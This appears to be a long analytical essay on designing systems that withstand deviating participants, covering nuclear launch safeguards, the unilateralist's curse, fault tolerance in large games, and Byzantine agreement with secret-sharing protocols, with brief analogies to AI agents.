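The *two-person rule* forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or to carry out a critical step alone. A *permissive action link* is a lock that blocks the use of a weapon until someone enters the right code, and the United States has fitted such locks since the 1960s. For land-based missiles, Abrams writes that even after the authorisation code arrives, four officers in two separate underground capsules must each decide to launch, and that any other capsule in the squadron can send a command that inhibits the launch.

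By contrast, submarine missiles had no coded locks in 1991, Abrams reports, so a captain and several officers acting together could have launched them without permission, and the Navy could not have stopped them. The rules protected against one deviant on board (t = 1) but not against a small group (t > 1).

The president's *sole authority* to order a launch began partly as another such safeguard. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that President Truman established it to limit what his generals could do. Until then, they had a great deal of freedom. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) traces the order to bomb Hiroshima to a directive that General Groves drafted and that the Secretary of War and the Army's Chief of Staff approved, and finds little sign that Truman had any part in issuing it. Truman took control of the weapons in August 1945, and in 1948 the National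 Security Council put in writing that the decision was the president's. President Kennedy said in 1962 that "from the point of view of logic there was no reason" for this arrangement, and that history had given presidents the power.

The safeguards have therefore made it very hard for anyone below the president to start a nuclear war, but they do little to constrain the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), a president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must follow lawful orders, and doubts about whether an order is lawful would probably lead to a consultation and perhaps a changed order, rather than a refusal. Presidents are also elected without having to pass the screening required of missile officers. Knight-Boyle mentions Nixon's heavy drinking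 before his resignation, Kennedy's strong pain medication, and Reagan's diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease five years after leaving office.

In *A Sobering Duty*, Kos studied how each president dealt with this power and found that most were horrified when they saw the war plans and tried to avoid using nuclear weapons. No president has used one since 1945. This is some reassurance, but eighty years without use can't establish that the risk is very low. If the chance of a disastrous order were 1 percent a year, there would still be a 45 percent chance of getting through eighty years without one.

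So one person can still do enormous harm, and the second premise holds. An AI agent with broad access to a power grid might be in a similar position, on a smaller scale. The American system comes close to withstanding any single deviant among the many thousands of people who handle the weapons, but it isn't 1-immune, because it would have to withstand a deviant president too.

### Whether threats and rewards work

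Nautilus' *Why Hasn't the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet?* (2015) describes the standoff between the nuclear powers as a Nash equilibrium, since neither superpower could gain by attacking first when the other would surely strike back. The standoff relies on this threat of retaliation, and such a threat works on someone who understands the situation and cares about the consequences. A launch crew that mistakes an exercise for a real order isn't weighing the consequences of disobedience, and a man who plans to kill himself that evening has little reason to fear a court martial.

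Still, threats can greatly reduce one kind of unreliable behaviour while hardly affecting another. In 1981 the American military introduced urine tests and a "zero tolerance" policy on drugs. The share of personnel who reported harm from their drug use, such as lost productivity, fell from 13–15 percent in 1980 to less than 4 percent in 1988. Drug use itself also fell, and Abrams is almost certain that the tests and the policy were the reason. Alcohol dependence stayed about the same over the period, despite education, stricter enforcement of drunk-driving rules and alcohol price controls.

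The third premise should therefore say that threats and rewards don't stop *all* such acts. The argument still holds with this change. If punishment halves the probability p, the expected harm also halves, but half of a nuclear war's expected harm can still be worth a lot of trouble to avoid. A designer who can use both punishment and physical limits has no reason other than cost to choose between them.

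### What a second key is worth

Suppose that 100 people each control a weapon, and that each independently goes wrong with probability 0.001 a year. This probability is invented, since nobody has a good estimate of the real one. The chance that none of them goes wrong in a year is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 9.5 percent.

Now suppose the same people work in 50 pairs, and a pair's weapons fire only if both members turn a key. If the two go wrong independently, the chance that both do so in the same year is 0.001², or one in a million. The yearly risk across all 50 pairs is about 0.005 percent, nearly two thousand times smaller than before.

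Most of that improvement depends on independence, and two people who share a shift, a commander and perhaps a bottle are not independent. Suppose that when one member of a pair goes wrong, the other goes along 5 percent of the time. Each pair then fails with probability 0.001 × 0.05, and the yearly risk for all 50 is about 0.25 percent. That is fifty times worse than with independent pairs, though still 38 times better than with people who can act alone. (The calculation treats 0.001 as a person's total chance of going wrong, including by following a partner. If it is only the chance of starting something, the risk doubles to 0.5 percent, because either member can start.)

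The protection from a second key in the missile capsule therefore depends heavily on the chance that the partner goes along. If a lieutenant has a private breakdown, that chance may be well below 5 percent, so the key gives a lot of protection. If an order carries the president's codes, the chance is supposed to be close to 100 percent, since the officers' job is to carry out such orders, so the key gives almost no protection against a disturbed president.

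### Orders that have to get through

A second key also adds another way for a rightful order to fail. If each keyholder independently fails to act on a genuine order 1 percent of the time, a pair fails 1 − 0.99², or about 2 percent, of the time. People who work on nuclear weapons call this the *always/never dilemma*, because the weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never go off otherwise. Sagan writes, in the passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that Americans demanded that their forces be effective even after a catastrophic attack, and also that there never be a serious accident or an unauthorised use.

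A third keyholder can make the dilemma much milder. Let any two out of three people fire a weapon, an arrangement like the vote among processors in the aircraft computer of the 1970s:

| Who must agree | Yearly risk of a wrongful launch | Chance that a rightful order fails at a given weapon |
|---|---|---|
| One person (100 people) | 9.5% | 1% |
| Both members of a pair (50 pairs) | 0.005% | 2% |
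| Any two of three (33 groups) | 0.01% | 0.03% |

When two out of three people must agree, the risk of a wrongful launch is twice that of the pairs, but a rightful order is far more likely to get through than with a single person. These figures again assume that people go wrong independently. If any two members of a group follow each other 5 percent of the time, the risk of a wrongful launch is up to about 0.5 percent.

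Requiring a second person's consent to launch doesn't remove the dilemma when there is little time to decide. The Congressional Research Service puts the flight time of a missile from Russia at around 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine closer to shore could take half as long. Some analysts think this leaves a president less than ten minutes to decide. China, as Abrams described it in 1991, had accepted a slower launch. It apparently had no coded locks, but it kept warheads off its missiles, so a crew needed two hours to launch one. This was a strong barrier against a deranged individual, but it would have been a serious handicap in a surprise attack.

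Safeguards may also weaken in war or a crisis, when people are under the most strain and checks are most needed. The American screening rules described the scheme as a peacetime programme that might be "impractical" to follow in war, and Abrams warned that commanders in a crisis would be likely to hand out release codes early to avoid delay.

Presidents have also lost their codes. Knight-Boyle recounts that President Clinton reportedly lost his for months, and that the FBI recovered President Reagan's from a hospital trash can after the attempt on his life in 1981. The codes identify the president, so a president without them might be unable to give a rightful order. These losses were therefore mainly failures of "always", though people usually cite them as evidence that the system is unsafe.

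The dilemma is weakest for a first strike, because waiting an hour for a second person's agreement does little harm when no attack is under way. Both sides of the American debate accept that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to consult Congress, and some members of Congress have proposed requiring its consent only for first use. The Congressional Research Service reports that other analysts defend the present system on the grounds that flexible options strengthen deterrence. Dumbacher adds that American allies want to know that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them, and that few members of Congress have backed the proposals. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports hearings and proposals on a wider range of measures after the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

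Somebody who breaks the rules may also prevent a disaster. In 1983, while the Soviet air-defence officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty, a new warning system reported five missiles coming from the United States. Petrov decided that it was probably a computer fault and, according to Nautilus, did not tell his superiors, who might have reacted more aggressively. There were no missiles, so forcing officers to pass on every warning would have made them more obedient that night but increased the danger.

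What Petrov did is compatible with immunity, which limits only the harm that deviators do to others. A designer can partly protect people from a rogue launch, while still allowing someone like Petrov to prevent one, by requiring several people to act and letting one person stop them. In 1962 Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine near Cuba, refused to agree when two colleagues wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and the submarine surfaced instead. Arkhipov didn't need to break any rule, because the others needed his consent. But the power to stop a launch can also be misused. If the five missiles had been real, Petrov's decision would have deprived the Soviet leaders of their warning, and a saboteur in his position could have done the same thing on purpose.

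### When extra safeguards reduce safety

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) argues that more protection does not always mean more safety. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan argues that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. The first is *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards fail together for the same reason. Every new guard is another person who might be working for the attackers, and a single traitor could defeat the whole force. The second is shirking, since a guard with many colleagues may leave the watching to them. The third is overconfidence, because people who feel well protected take more risks.

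In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) describes a model that Sagan used for shirking. One guard alone is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the force fails only when all its guards fail, two guards are better than one, but five are much worse than one, and six are useless.

Bunn's reply is that the result depends on subtracting 15 points each time. If each new guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of whatever it was, the collapse disappears, and with 5 percent the force becomes almost perfect:

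| Number of guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard takes off 15 percent | Each new guard takes off 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds the multiplying version more plausible because many facilities worldwide employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently don't think a sixth guard makes the other five worthless. No public data show how strong the effect is. Bunn suggests measuring it in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already hold, though guards who know a test is coming are unlikely to shirk during it.

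Sagan's model also leaves out some ways that adding guards can reduce or improve security. After 2001, some power plants increased guard coverage by having existing guards work longer hours, and guards perform worse when they are tired. Hurried hiring can also mean weaker background checks. On the other hand, guards at some plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might have stayed to fight.

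*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. In an earlier version of the paper, common-cause failure could make extra guards harmful and shirking made matters worse, but overconfidence alone did not make the system backfire. A simulation can show that Sagan's mechanisms can make extra guards backfire, but not how often they do.

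The strength of the argument about arbitrary acts depends heavily on what power the extra person receives. A new guard with a gun and a set of keys may be able to do harm alone, so the risk of a traitor grows with every hire, but a second officer whose consent is needed for a launch can't launch alone. Bunn points out that a bigger staff makes a two-person rule possible, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. Sagan's worry about traitors is therefore a strong reason not to add people who can each act alone, but a much weaker reason not to add people who must agree before anyone can act.

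Shirking is a danger in both cases. If each officer assumes that the other has checked the order, the chance that a partner goes along with a mistake may rise from 5 to 50 percent, which would raise the yearly risk in the earlier example from 0.25 to 2.5 percent. The pairs would still be safer than 100 people acting alone. But if the designer trusted the pairs enough to relax the screening, and each person became four times as likely to go wrong, the risk would be about 10 percent, slightly higher than for 100 people acting alone under the original screening.

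### Well-meaning people with mistaken judgement

The same danger exists when everyone is sane, honest and devoted to the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who can each carry out the same project alone. Each wants to go ahead only if the project would do more good than harm, but can only estimate its value. A harmful project goes ahead if even one person overestimates its value by enough, and this becomes more likely as the number of people grows.

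In their model, the project's true value is V, and each person's estimate is V plus a random error. Let F(x) be the probability that the error is at most x. A person wrongly judges a harmful project to be good with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and the probability that at least one of N people does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

This is the formula behind the 9.5 percent risk from 100 keyholders, except that p now comes from errors of judgement. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each person then has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the value to be positive. With four people, the project has about a 50 percent chance of going ahead, and with five, about 58 percent.

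A rule that demands everyone's agreement has the opposite fault, because the most pessimistic person then decides. For five people and the same errors, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Harmful project (value −1) goes ahead | Good project (value +1) does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | 0.01% |
| At least three must agree | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

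This is the always/never dilemma again, except that the danger comes from mistaken judgement rather than malice or breakdown. A majority vote performs well in both columns because one person's large error can't decide the outcome.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided that this fear had been exaggerated, and left the Manhattan Project. It is hard to say whether speaking up was a mistake, but other scientists might have noticed the same thing, and only one of them had to speak up to start the project. Thomas Austin, a landowner, made a clearer mistake in 1859 when he released a small number of European rabbits in Australia, expecting them to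 do little harm. They multiplied and stripped large areas of farmland.

Rewards for good outcomes wouldn't have helped, since both people already believed they were doing something good or at least harmless. A penalty for acting alone might have deterred Austin, but it would be less likely to stop someone who believed, as Rotblat did, that staying silent might lose a war.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They can do this by sharing information, deferring to a vote or raising their own standard of evidence. In one version of the model, where projects are on average neither good nor bad, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate of a project's value above 0. With two people who can't communicate, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and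 with four, above 1. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that when such people are identical and share the same goals, the best strategy they can all adopt is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could improve the expected result by departing from it alone.

But that equilibrium does not guarantee protection against someone who departs from it anyway. If four of the five people refuse to act alone and the fifth ignores the principle, a project of value −1 still has a 16 percent chance of going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Four agree to abide by a vote, and the fifth intends to proceed whatever the result. A requirement that three people turn a key would constrain even those who don't accept the principle, but only where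 a designer can impose it, and nobody can impose it on five sovereign countries.

The main objection to the principle is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and the forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses it to argue against them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that a vote could include the public as well as people with security clearances. They also suggest that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone benefited them.

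The objection is strong against a general rule of conformity, and putting every scientist and civil servant under a two-person rule would be a mistake. It is much weaker against requiring a second person's approval for acts that kill many people and can't be undone. Readers could debate Ellsberg's leak afterwards and the government could respond to it, but nobody could have recalled the submarine's torpedo after launch.

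## When large numbers protect a system by themselves

The argument about nuclear weapons depends on one person being able to harm many. A missile crew can, but a commuter usually can't, partly because there are so many other commuters. Gradwohl and Reingold (2014), in *Fault tolerance in large games*, call large games "innately fault tolerant". If that held for every large system, designers could avoid a lot of work. Gradwohl and Reingold prove strong results for two classes of large game, and in one of them the protection may not be worth having.

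### A thousand drivers and two roads

*Large Games* (Gradwohl and Kalai, 2021) reviews this research using a game about an epidemic. Staying home has a fixed payoff, while going out becomes less attractive as more people do it. Drivers face the same kind of choice between two roads.

Suppose 1,001 drivers travel to the same town each morning. The long road always takes 45 minutes. The short road takes 15 + 60p minutes, where p is the fraction of the other drivers who choose it. If 501 drivers take the short road, each of them shares it with 500 of the 1,000 others, so the trip takes 15 + 30 = 45 minutes. Nobody can save time by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

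One morning, a driver who should have taken the long road takes the short one for no reason. Each of the 501 drivers already there now takes 45.06 minutes, 3.6 seconds longer than before. If the same driver does this every day, another driver can switch to the long road, and everyone's trip takes 45 minutes again.

At Halpern's bargaining table, if one person leaves, everyone who stays loses their whole payoff, however many they are, and a larger table is more likely to lose somebody. If each participant has a 1 percent chance of deviating, the chance that nobody leaves a table of 1,001 people is about 1 in 23,000. With the same 1 percent chance, about 10 of the 1,001 drivers will deviate on a typical morning, and even if all 10 take the short road, together they delay each of the others by 36 seconds.

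Adding drivers spreads the harm more thinly but doesn't reduce the total. The stray driver delays 501 people by 3.6 seconds each, which adds up to 30 minutes. With 10,001 drivers, the delay is 0.36 seconds for each of 5,001 people, which is again 30 minutes. Spreading the harm is fine for delays, because hardly anyone notices a third of a second, but not for a factory that raises the yearly risk of death by one in a million for each of a million people, since it kills about one of them a year. Immunity limits the loss to each person but not the total, so a designer who allows small losses could approve the factory.

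### Two classes of large game

In the first class, no player can change another player's payoff by more than a small amount γ, whatever everyone else is doing. On the roads, γ is 60/(n − 1) minutes for n drivers. Yu restates Gradwohl and Reingold's theorem that in every Nash equilibrium of a game in this class, t deviators lower anyone else's payoff by at most γt. This is because if the deviators switch one after another, each switch lowers that payoff by at most γ.

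The theorem also says that no member of a coalition of t + 1 players can gain more than 3γt. (The same counting gives an even lower limit of γt, because a member who deviates alone gains nothing, and each of the t accomplices can then add at most γ.)

If γ shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of players, the system can tolerate proportionally more deviators as it grows. Every driver's loss stays below one minute with up to 16 stray drivers out of 1,001, or 166 out of 10,001. But Gradwohl and Kalai point out that γ can stay large if payoffs change steeply. If a bridge on the short road jams as soon as more than half of the other drivers use it, one extra car can delay everybody, even with a million drivers.

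The second class is *anonymous games*, in which a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action but not on who they are. One player may have a large effect in these games, and the result is weaker. In an approximate equilibrium, nobody can gain more than a little by deviating. If the number of actions is fixed, an anonymous game with n players has at least one such equilibrium that tolerates a number of deviators proportional to √n.

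Peretz, Schreiber and Schulte-Geers (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Perturbed Anonymous Games*, help to explain the square root. They imagine a party where some people prefer an even number of guests and others an odd number. One unexpected guest changes the result for everyone, however large the party. But if everybody sometimes acts at random, the number is uncertain anyway, and one more guest matters much less. For games with two actions, in which each of n players acts at random with probability δ, they show that one player can change another's expected payoff by at most about

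(1 − δ)/√(πnδ(1 − δ/2)),

as a share of the full range of payoffs. If δ is 2 percent, this is about 4 percent for 10,000 players and 0.4 percent for a million. Each deviator counts for something like 1/√n, so their combined effect stays small only while there are far fewer than √n of them.

This protection can lower everyone's payoff. Suppose each guest gets 1 if an even number of guests attend and 0 if the number is odd. If they all stay away, each gets 1, but a single erratic guest who attends reduces everyone to 0. If they all toss a fair coin to decide instead, each gets 1/2 on average, and no erratic guest can change that, because one fair toss is enough to make odd and even equally likely. Both plans are equilibria, but the one that withstands deviators gives each guest half as much. The bargaining table is also an anonymous game, and the equilibrium that tolerates deviators there is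 the one in which everybody goes home. The theorem about anonymous games therefore guarantees that a robust equilibrium exists, but not that its payoffs are desirable.

### How many people must follow the plan

In *Beyond Dominance and Nash*, Kalai and Kalai (2023) measure the strength of an equilibrium by its *critical mass*, the smallest number m such that, whenever at least m players follow the plan, following it is best for every player, whatever the rest do. The *resilience index* is the total number of players, n, minus the critical mass, which is the number of defectors the plan can withstand. This index is one less than Kalai's defection index. A plan that is best for each player regardless of what the others do has a critical mass of 1. An equilibrium that a single defector can upset has a critical mass of n and a resilience of 0.

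In the paper's main example, each of 100,000 citizens must decide on the same day whether to rebel. A citizen who acquiesces gets 0. The government jails one rebel, chosen at random, for a day. That rebel gets −1 and every other rebel gets 2. A lone rebel is sure to go to jail, but if there are two, each can expect (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Once one citizen is certain to rebel, rebelling is best for all the others. So although full rebellion and full acquiescence are both Nash equilibria, full rebellion has a critical mass of 2 and a resilience of 99,998, while full acquiescence has a critical mass of 100,000 and a resilience of 0.

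Now let the government arrest up to 100 rebels and jail each for a year, which gives them −365. With r rebels, where r is at least 100, each can expect

(−365 × 100 + 2(r − 100))/r = 2 − 36,700/r.

This is negative until r reaches 18,350, which is the new critical mass for rebellion. Full acquiescence, which one rebel could upset before, now withstands up to 18,349 rebels. Only the punishment has changed, not the size of the population.

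Preliminary experiments by Kim, Min and Wooders, which Kalai and Kalai cite, provide some evidence that critical mass predicts what people do. In games where a joint hunt succeeds only if enough players join, people were significantly more likely to join when the hunt needed fewer players.

But the resilience index, like the defection index, doesn't measure harm. Under the milder policy, full acquiescence has a resilience of 0, yet a lone rebel doesn't harm the citizens who acquiesce, because they still get 0. The roads also have a resilience of 0, because after one stray driver joins the short road, any other driver there could save 3.6 seconds by switching. The bargaining table has the same resilience, but there the others lose everything when one player deviates. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for how much players could gain or lose, a weakness it shares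 with Nash equilibrium. Gradwohl and Kalai suggest ignoring any gain smaller than some threshold. With a threshold of one minute, the equilibrium on the roads withstands up to 16 stray drivers.

### Influence that size does not dilute

A system can have a huge number of participants and still depend on one of them. Kalai and Kalai describe a chip producer who prefers to make one type of chip, and any number of users who each get a payoff of 1 for matching the producer's choice and −1 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses the producer's favourite, and this equilibrium passes most of the usual tests, including trembling-hand perfection. But if a political crisis makes the producer switch, every user's payoff falls from 1 to −1. A user who picks the wrong chip hurts nobody else. With 1,000 users, almost all the participants are harmless and the average influence is tiny, so a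 designer has to look at the most influential participant rather than the typical one.

Some systems become concentrated without anyone planning it. On Gnutella, only about 110 hosts gave nearly half of the responses. It would hardly have mattered if one of them had left, but it would have if they had all left together.

Influence can also depend on how participants group themselves. Vasal and Berry (2020), in *Fault Tolerant Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, describe six players who each choose A, B or C and get 1 if at least one other player makes the same choice. Suppose that two choose each option. If one player from A and one from B both move to C, their former partners are left alone with 0. If all six choose A, any four can deviate and the other two still have each other. The number of players and the rules are the same, but in the first arrangement each player depends on one partner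 and in the second on any of five. (Crowding onto A has its own danger if A itself can fail.)

Gradwohl and Kalai give a similar warning about networks. If a person's payoff depends on the fraction of their neighbours who go out, the number that matters is how many neighbours they have, not the country's population. They also note that several results on large games assume people's circumstances are independent. In their counterexample, most people decide whether to go out after learning whether that evening's television programme is good, so they all stay in or all go out.

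A navigation app could do the same on the roads. Suppose 667 of the 1,001 drivers follow one app, which normally splits them evenly between the two roads, and the other 334 split evenly on their own. If a bug sends all the app's users down the short road, 834 drivers will be on it and the trip will take 65 minutes instead of 45. The app is in effect a single participant with 667 cars, and many AI agents running the same model could also amount to a single participant.

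Small effects may also build up when participants keep adjusting to one another. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) considers agents that learn over time, where one of them has almost no effect on another. In the family of games it studies, the guaranteed quality of the outcome falls as the number of possible combinations of actions rises. If the effect is at most 0.001, three agents with two actions each have 8 combinations and a guarantee of about 0.94 out of 1. With ten such agents, there are 1,024 combinations and the guarantee falls to zero. Agents with a guarantee of zero won't necessarily do badly, but the paper constructs large games in which they do.

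The calculation for the roads also assumes that the worst a driver can do is choose the wrong road. A driver who crashes on the short road could block it for 501 people. The deviators in these theorems can choose any action in the model, but a Byzantine participant may do things the modeller never listed. A designer who relies on a small γ therefore needs to be sure that the list of possible actions is complete, which is much easier when people are filling in a voting form than when they are driving a car.

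### Lowering influence before adding safeguards

Designers can often change how much one participant matters. At the bargaining table, the trouble comes from the rule that everyone must stay. Suppose instead that those who remain can still make a deal, and that each gets 2 multiplied by the fraction of the others who stay. With 100 people, the two rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Loss to each of the others if one leaves | Total loss to the others | Departures that "everyone stays" survives |
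|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must stay | 2 | 198 | 0 |
| Payoff depends on the fraction who stay | 0.02 | 2 | 49 |

If everybody stays, each person still gets 2, so the change doesn't reduce anyone's payoff in that case. Other systems need other changes. Chip users could have a second producer of compatible chips, and a road authority could replace the bridge that jams with one where traffic slows gradually.

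There is a good case for trying the new rule at the table before adding guards or inspectors, because it brings in nobody who might betray the system. It also works the same whether a person leaves out of malice, out of confusion or because a pipe burst at home.

The objection is that influence can protect people too. A rule requiring unanimous agreement gives each person a veto, which someone may need if the others mean to cheat them. Arkhipov's veto on the Soviet submarine did good in this way. Designers should therefore be more willing to reduce a participant's power to cause harm than the power to stop it, where the two can be separated. They can't be separated in bargaining, because walking out both vetoes the deal and causes the harm.

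Sometimes the task itself gives one participant a lot of influence. Changing the payoffs won't make a nuclear warhead less destructive, and whoever flies a passenger jet is able to crash it. A designer can then only divide control among several people or machines, and has to work out how many are needed.

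## What protection can be guaranteed, and with how many participants

The number of participants a design needs depends on how they communicate, whether they can prove who said what, and whether threats work on those who deviate. Adding one or two participants is not always enough. For example, three participants who can only send unsigned messages cannot be sure of agreeing on a plan if one of them may be a traitor.

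### Three participants and one traitor

The generals in Lamport, Shostak and Pease's story face a problem called *Byzantine agreement*. A commander orders the others to attack or retreat, but up to t of the n participants, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. A solution must ensure that all loyal participants make the same decision and that, if the commander is loyal, they follow the commander's order.

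Suppose A commands two lieutenants, B and C, who tell each other what A said. Here is what the loyal lieutenants hear, depending on who the traitor is:

| Traitor | What B hears | What C hears |
|---|---|---|
| C | "Attack" from A; "A said retreat" from C | (C is the traitor) |
| A | "Attack" from A; "A said retreat" from C | "Retreat" from A; "A said attack" from B |
| B | (B is the traitor) | "Retreat" from A; "A said attack" from B |

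If lieutenant C is the traitor, the commander, A, is loyal and has ordered an attack, so lieutenant B must attack. B hears the same messages when A is the traitor, so B attacks then too. If B is the traitor, A is loyal and has ordered a retreat, so C must retreat. By the same reasoning, C also retreats when A is the traitor. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

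Exchanging more messages doesn't help, because a lying lieutenant can keep behaving exactly like a loyal one who received the other order. Randomisation doesn't help enough either. In their 2007 paper on mediators, Abraham and colleagues prove that, even for a weaker form of agreement, no randomised protocol both always succeeds and finishes in a finite time on average.

The same argument covers any group in which a third or more may be traitors. Suppose nine participants had a protocol that withstood three traitors. A, B and C could then each play three of the nine parts, and a traitor among them would control only three parts. A, B and C could therefore agree despite one traitor, which is impossible. Agreement without signatures thus requires n > 3t, where n is the number of participants and t the number of traitors.

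Four participants are enough to withstand one traitor. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant passes it on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three reports. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant gets the true order in at least two of the three reports. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they make the same decision.

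Three participants are enough if they sign their messages. C can't show B an order to retreat with A's signature unless A signed one. If A signs conflicting orders, B and C discover this when they compare them, and both can fall back on a decision they agreed on beforehand. This works only if B and C can recognize A's signature and nobody can forge it.

Byzantine agreement ensures that loyal participants follow the same plan, but it doesn't ensure that the plan is a good one. If a treacherous commander sends everyone the same order for a disastrous attack, all the loyal participants attack. Similarly, a perfect agreement protocol among missile crews would correctly deliver a deranged president's order to all of them. To guard against bad orders, the participants have to contribute judgements of their own, for example by voting.

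### Doing without a trusted mediator

A *mediator* is a trusted third party that collects messages and tells each player what to do. Halpern points out that a mediator makes Byzantine agreement trivial, since the general tells the mediator and the mediator tells the soldiers. A mediator could also count votes without revealing who cast them. But a mediator is one more participant who can harm everybody, and the designer was trying to protect against such participants in the first place.

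Abraham and colleagues work out when players can get the same result by talking among themselves as they would with a mediator. They start from a plan that is (k,t)-robust with the mediator, meaning that up to t deviators can't hurt the others and no group of up to k players can gain by deviating. The players *implement* the mediator if their conversation is also (k,t)-robust and leads to the same actions with the same probabilities. The model assumes that talking doesn't itself affect payoffs.

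The basic tool is *secret sharing*, which lets a group hold a number that no small part of the group knows. Take k = t = 1, so that up to two players may be working together. A dealer draws a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each player one other point on it. Two players who pool their points learn nothing about the secret, because parabolas through those points can cross the axis at any height. (For this to be exactly true, real protocols use remainders after division by a prime number.) Three players can recover the secret, because three points determine the parabola. The players can also calculate with numbers they can't see. If each of them adds their share of one vote to their share of another, the results are shares of the total.

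When the players combine their points to recover a number, up to two of them may lie. With seven players, at least five points are still on the true parabola. A false parabola crosses the true one at most twice, so it can pass through at most four of the points, two true and two false. The players can therefore trust any parabola that passes through five of the points. With six players this method fails, because only four points are sure to be on the true parabola, and a false one can also pass through four.

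A curve that hides a number from k + t players can share up to k + t points with a false curve. If k + t players lie, the true curve still passes through at least n − (k + t) of the reported points, and a false one passes through at most 2(k + t), so the players need n > 3k + 3t to be sure of telling them apart. With that many players, they don't need to know one another's payoffs, and the conversation ends within a fixed number of rounds.

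Six players are enough if they know one another's payoffs and have a *punishment strategy*, a way of playing that leaves deviators worse off than the plan would have, even if k + t players refuse to join in. Only one of the two possible liars is now unpredictable, and the other lies only when it benefits from lying. The players accept a parabola only if it passes through at least five of the six points. If the unpredictable player lies alone, the true parabola still passes through five. If both lie, no parabola passes through five, so everyone switches to the punishment, and the self-interested liar ends up worse off than if it had told the truth. With five players, the same rule would require only four points, and a false parabola could pass through two honest points and the two liars' points. The general limit is n > 2k + 3t.

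The six-player method needs one fewer player than the seven-player method, but it is more fragile. If both liars are unpredictable, the threat of punishment deters neither of them and the six players end up punishing everyone, whereas seven players would still have recovered the number.

Punishment also requires a conversation with no fixed end. In an example from the 2007 paper, three players each hold part of a secret bit, and each must state the bit at the end. If all are right, each gets 1. A player who is wrong gets −3, and a player who is right while someone else is wrong gets 2. If everyone knows that the conversation will end by a certain round, there must be a last round in which somebody still has something to learn. A player who sends false messages in that round still learns the secret from the others, may leave another player to guess it, and can no longer be punished. If the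 length is random instead, a liar risks being caught before the secret comes out. The others then all answer 0, and the liar can expect at most −1/2. Abraham and colleagues point out that an earlier three-player protocol by the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath had a fixed length and so could not work in general.

Further equipment lowers the numbers again. A *broadcast channel* ensures that everyone receives the same message, so nobody can tell B one thing and C another. Cryptography helps if no player has enough computing power to break it. A *public-key infrastructure* is a trusted directory that lets players check one another's signatures. The smallest sufficient numbers of players are as follows:

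| Limit | What the players need | k = 1, t = 1 | k = 5, t = 1 | k = 1, t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Private channels only | 7 | 19 | 19 |
| n > 2k + 3t | Known payoffs and a punishment strategy | 6 | 14 | 18 |
| n > 2k + 2t | A broadcast channel | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| n > k + t | Cryptography and a trusted directory of keys | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The guarantee in the last three rows is approximate, meaning a deviator might gain a small amount ε, which the designer can choose. For each limit, there is some game in which fewer players can't replace the mediator, though in many games they can.

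The two right-hand columns show how many more players a system needs when its designer doesn't know why people deviate. Each column has six potential deviators. With a punishment strategy, 14 players are enough if five of the six are selfish, but 18 are needed if five are unpredictable. A designer who can tell the two kinds apart in advance therefore needs four fewer players. With cryptography, the difference is eight.

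The directory of keys makes the largest difference, but players can't always create one themselves. With k = t = 1, four players can't create one just by talking, so it has to come from outside. Someone must then run it honestly, which means the players still need a trusted party to do part of the mediator's job.

### When messages can be late

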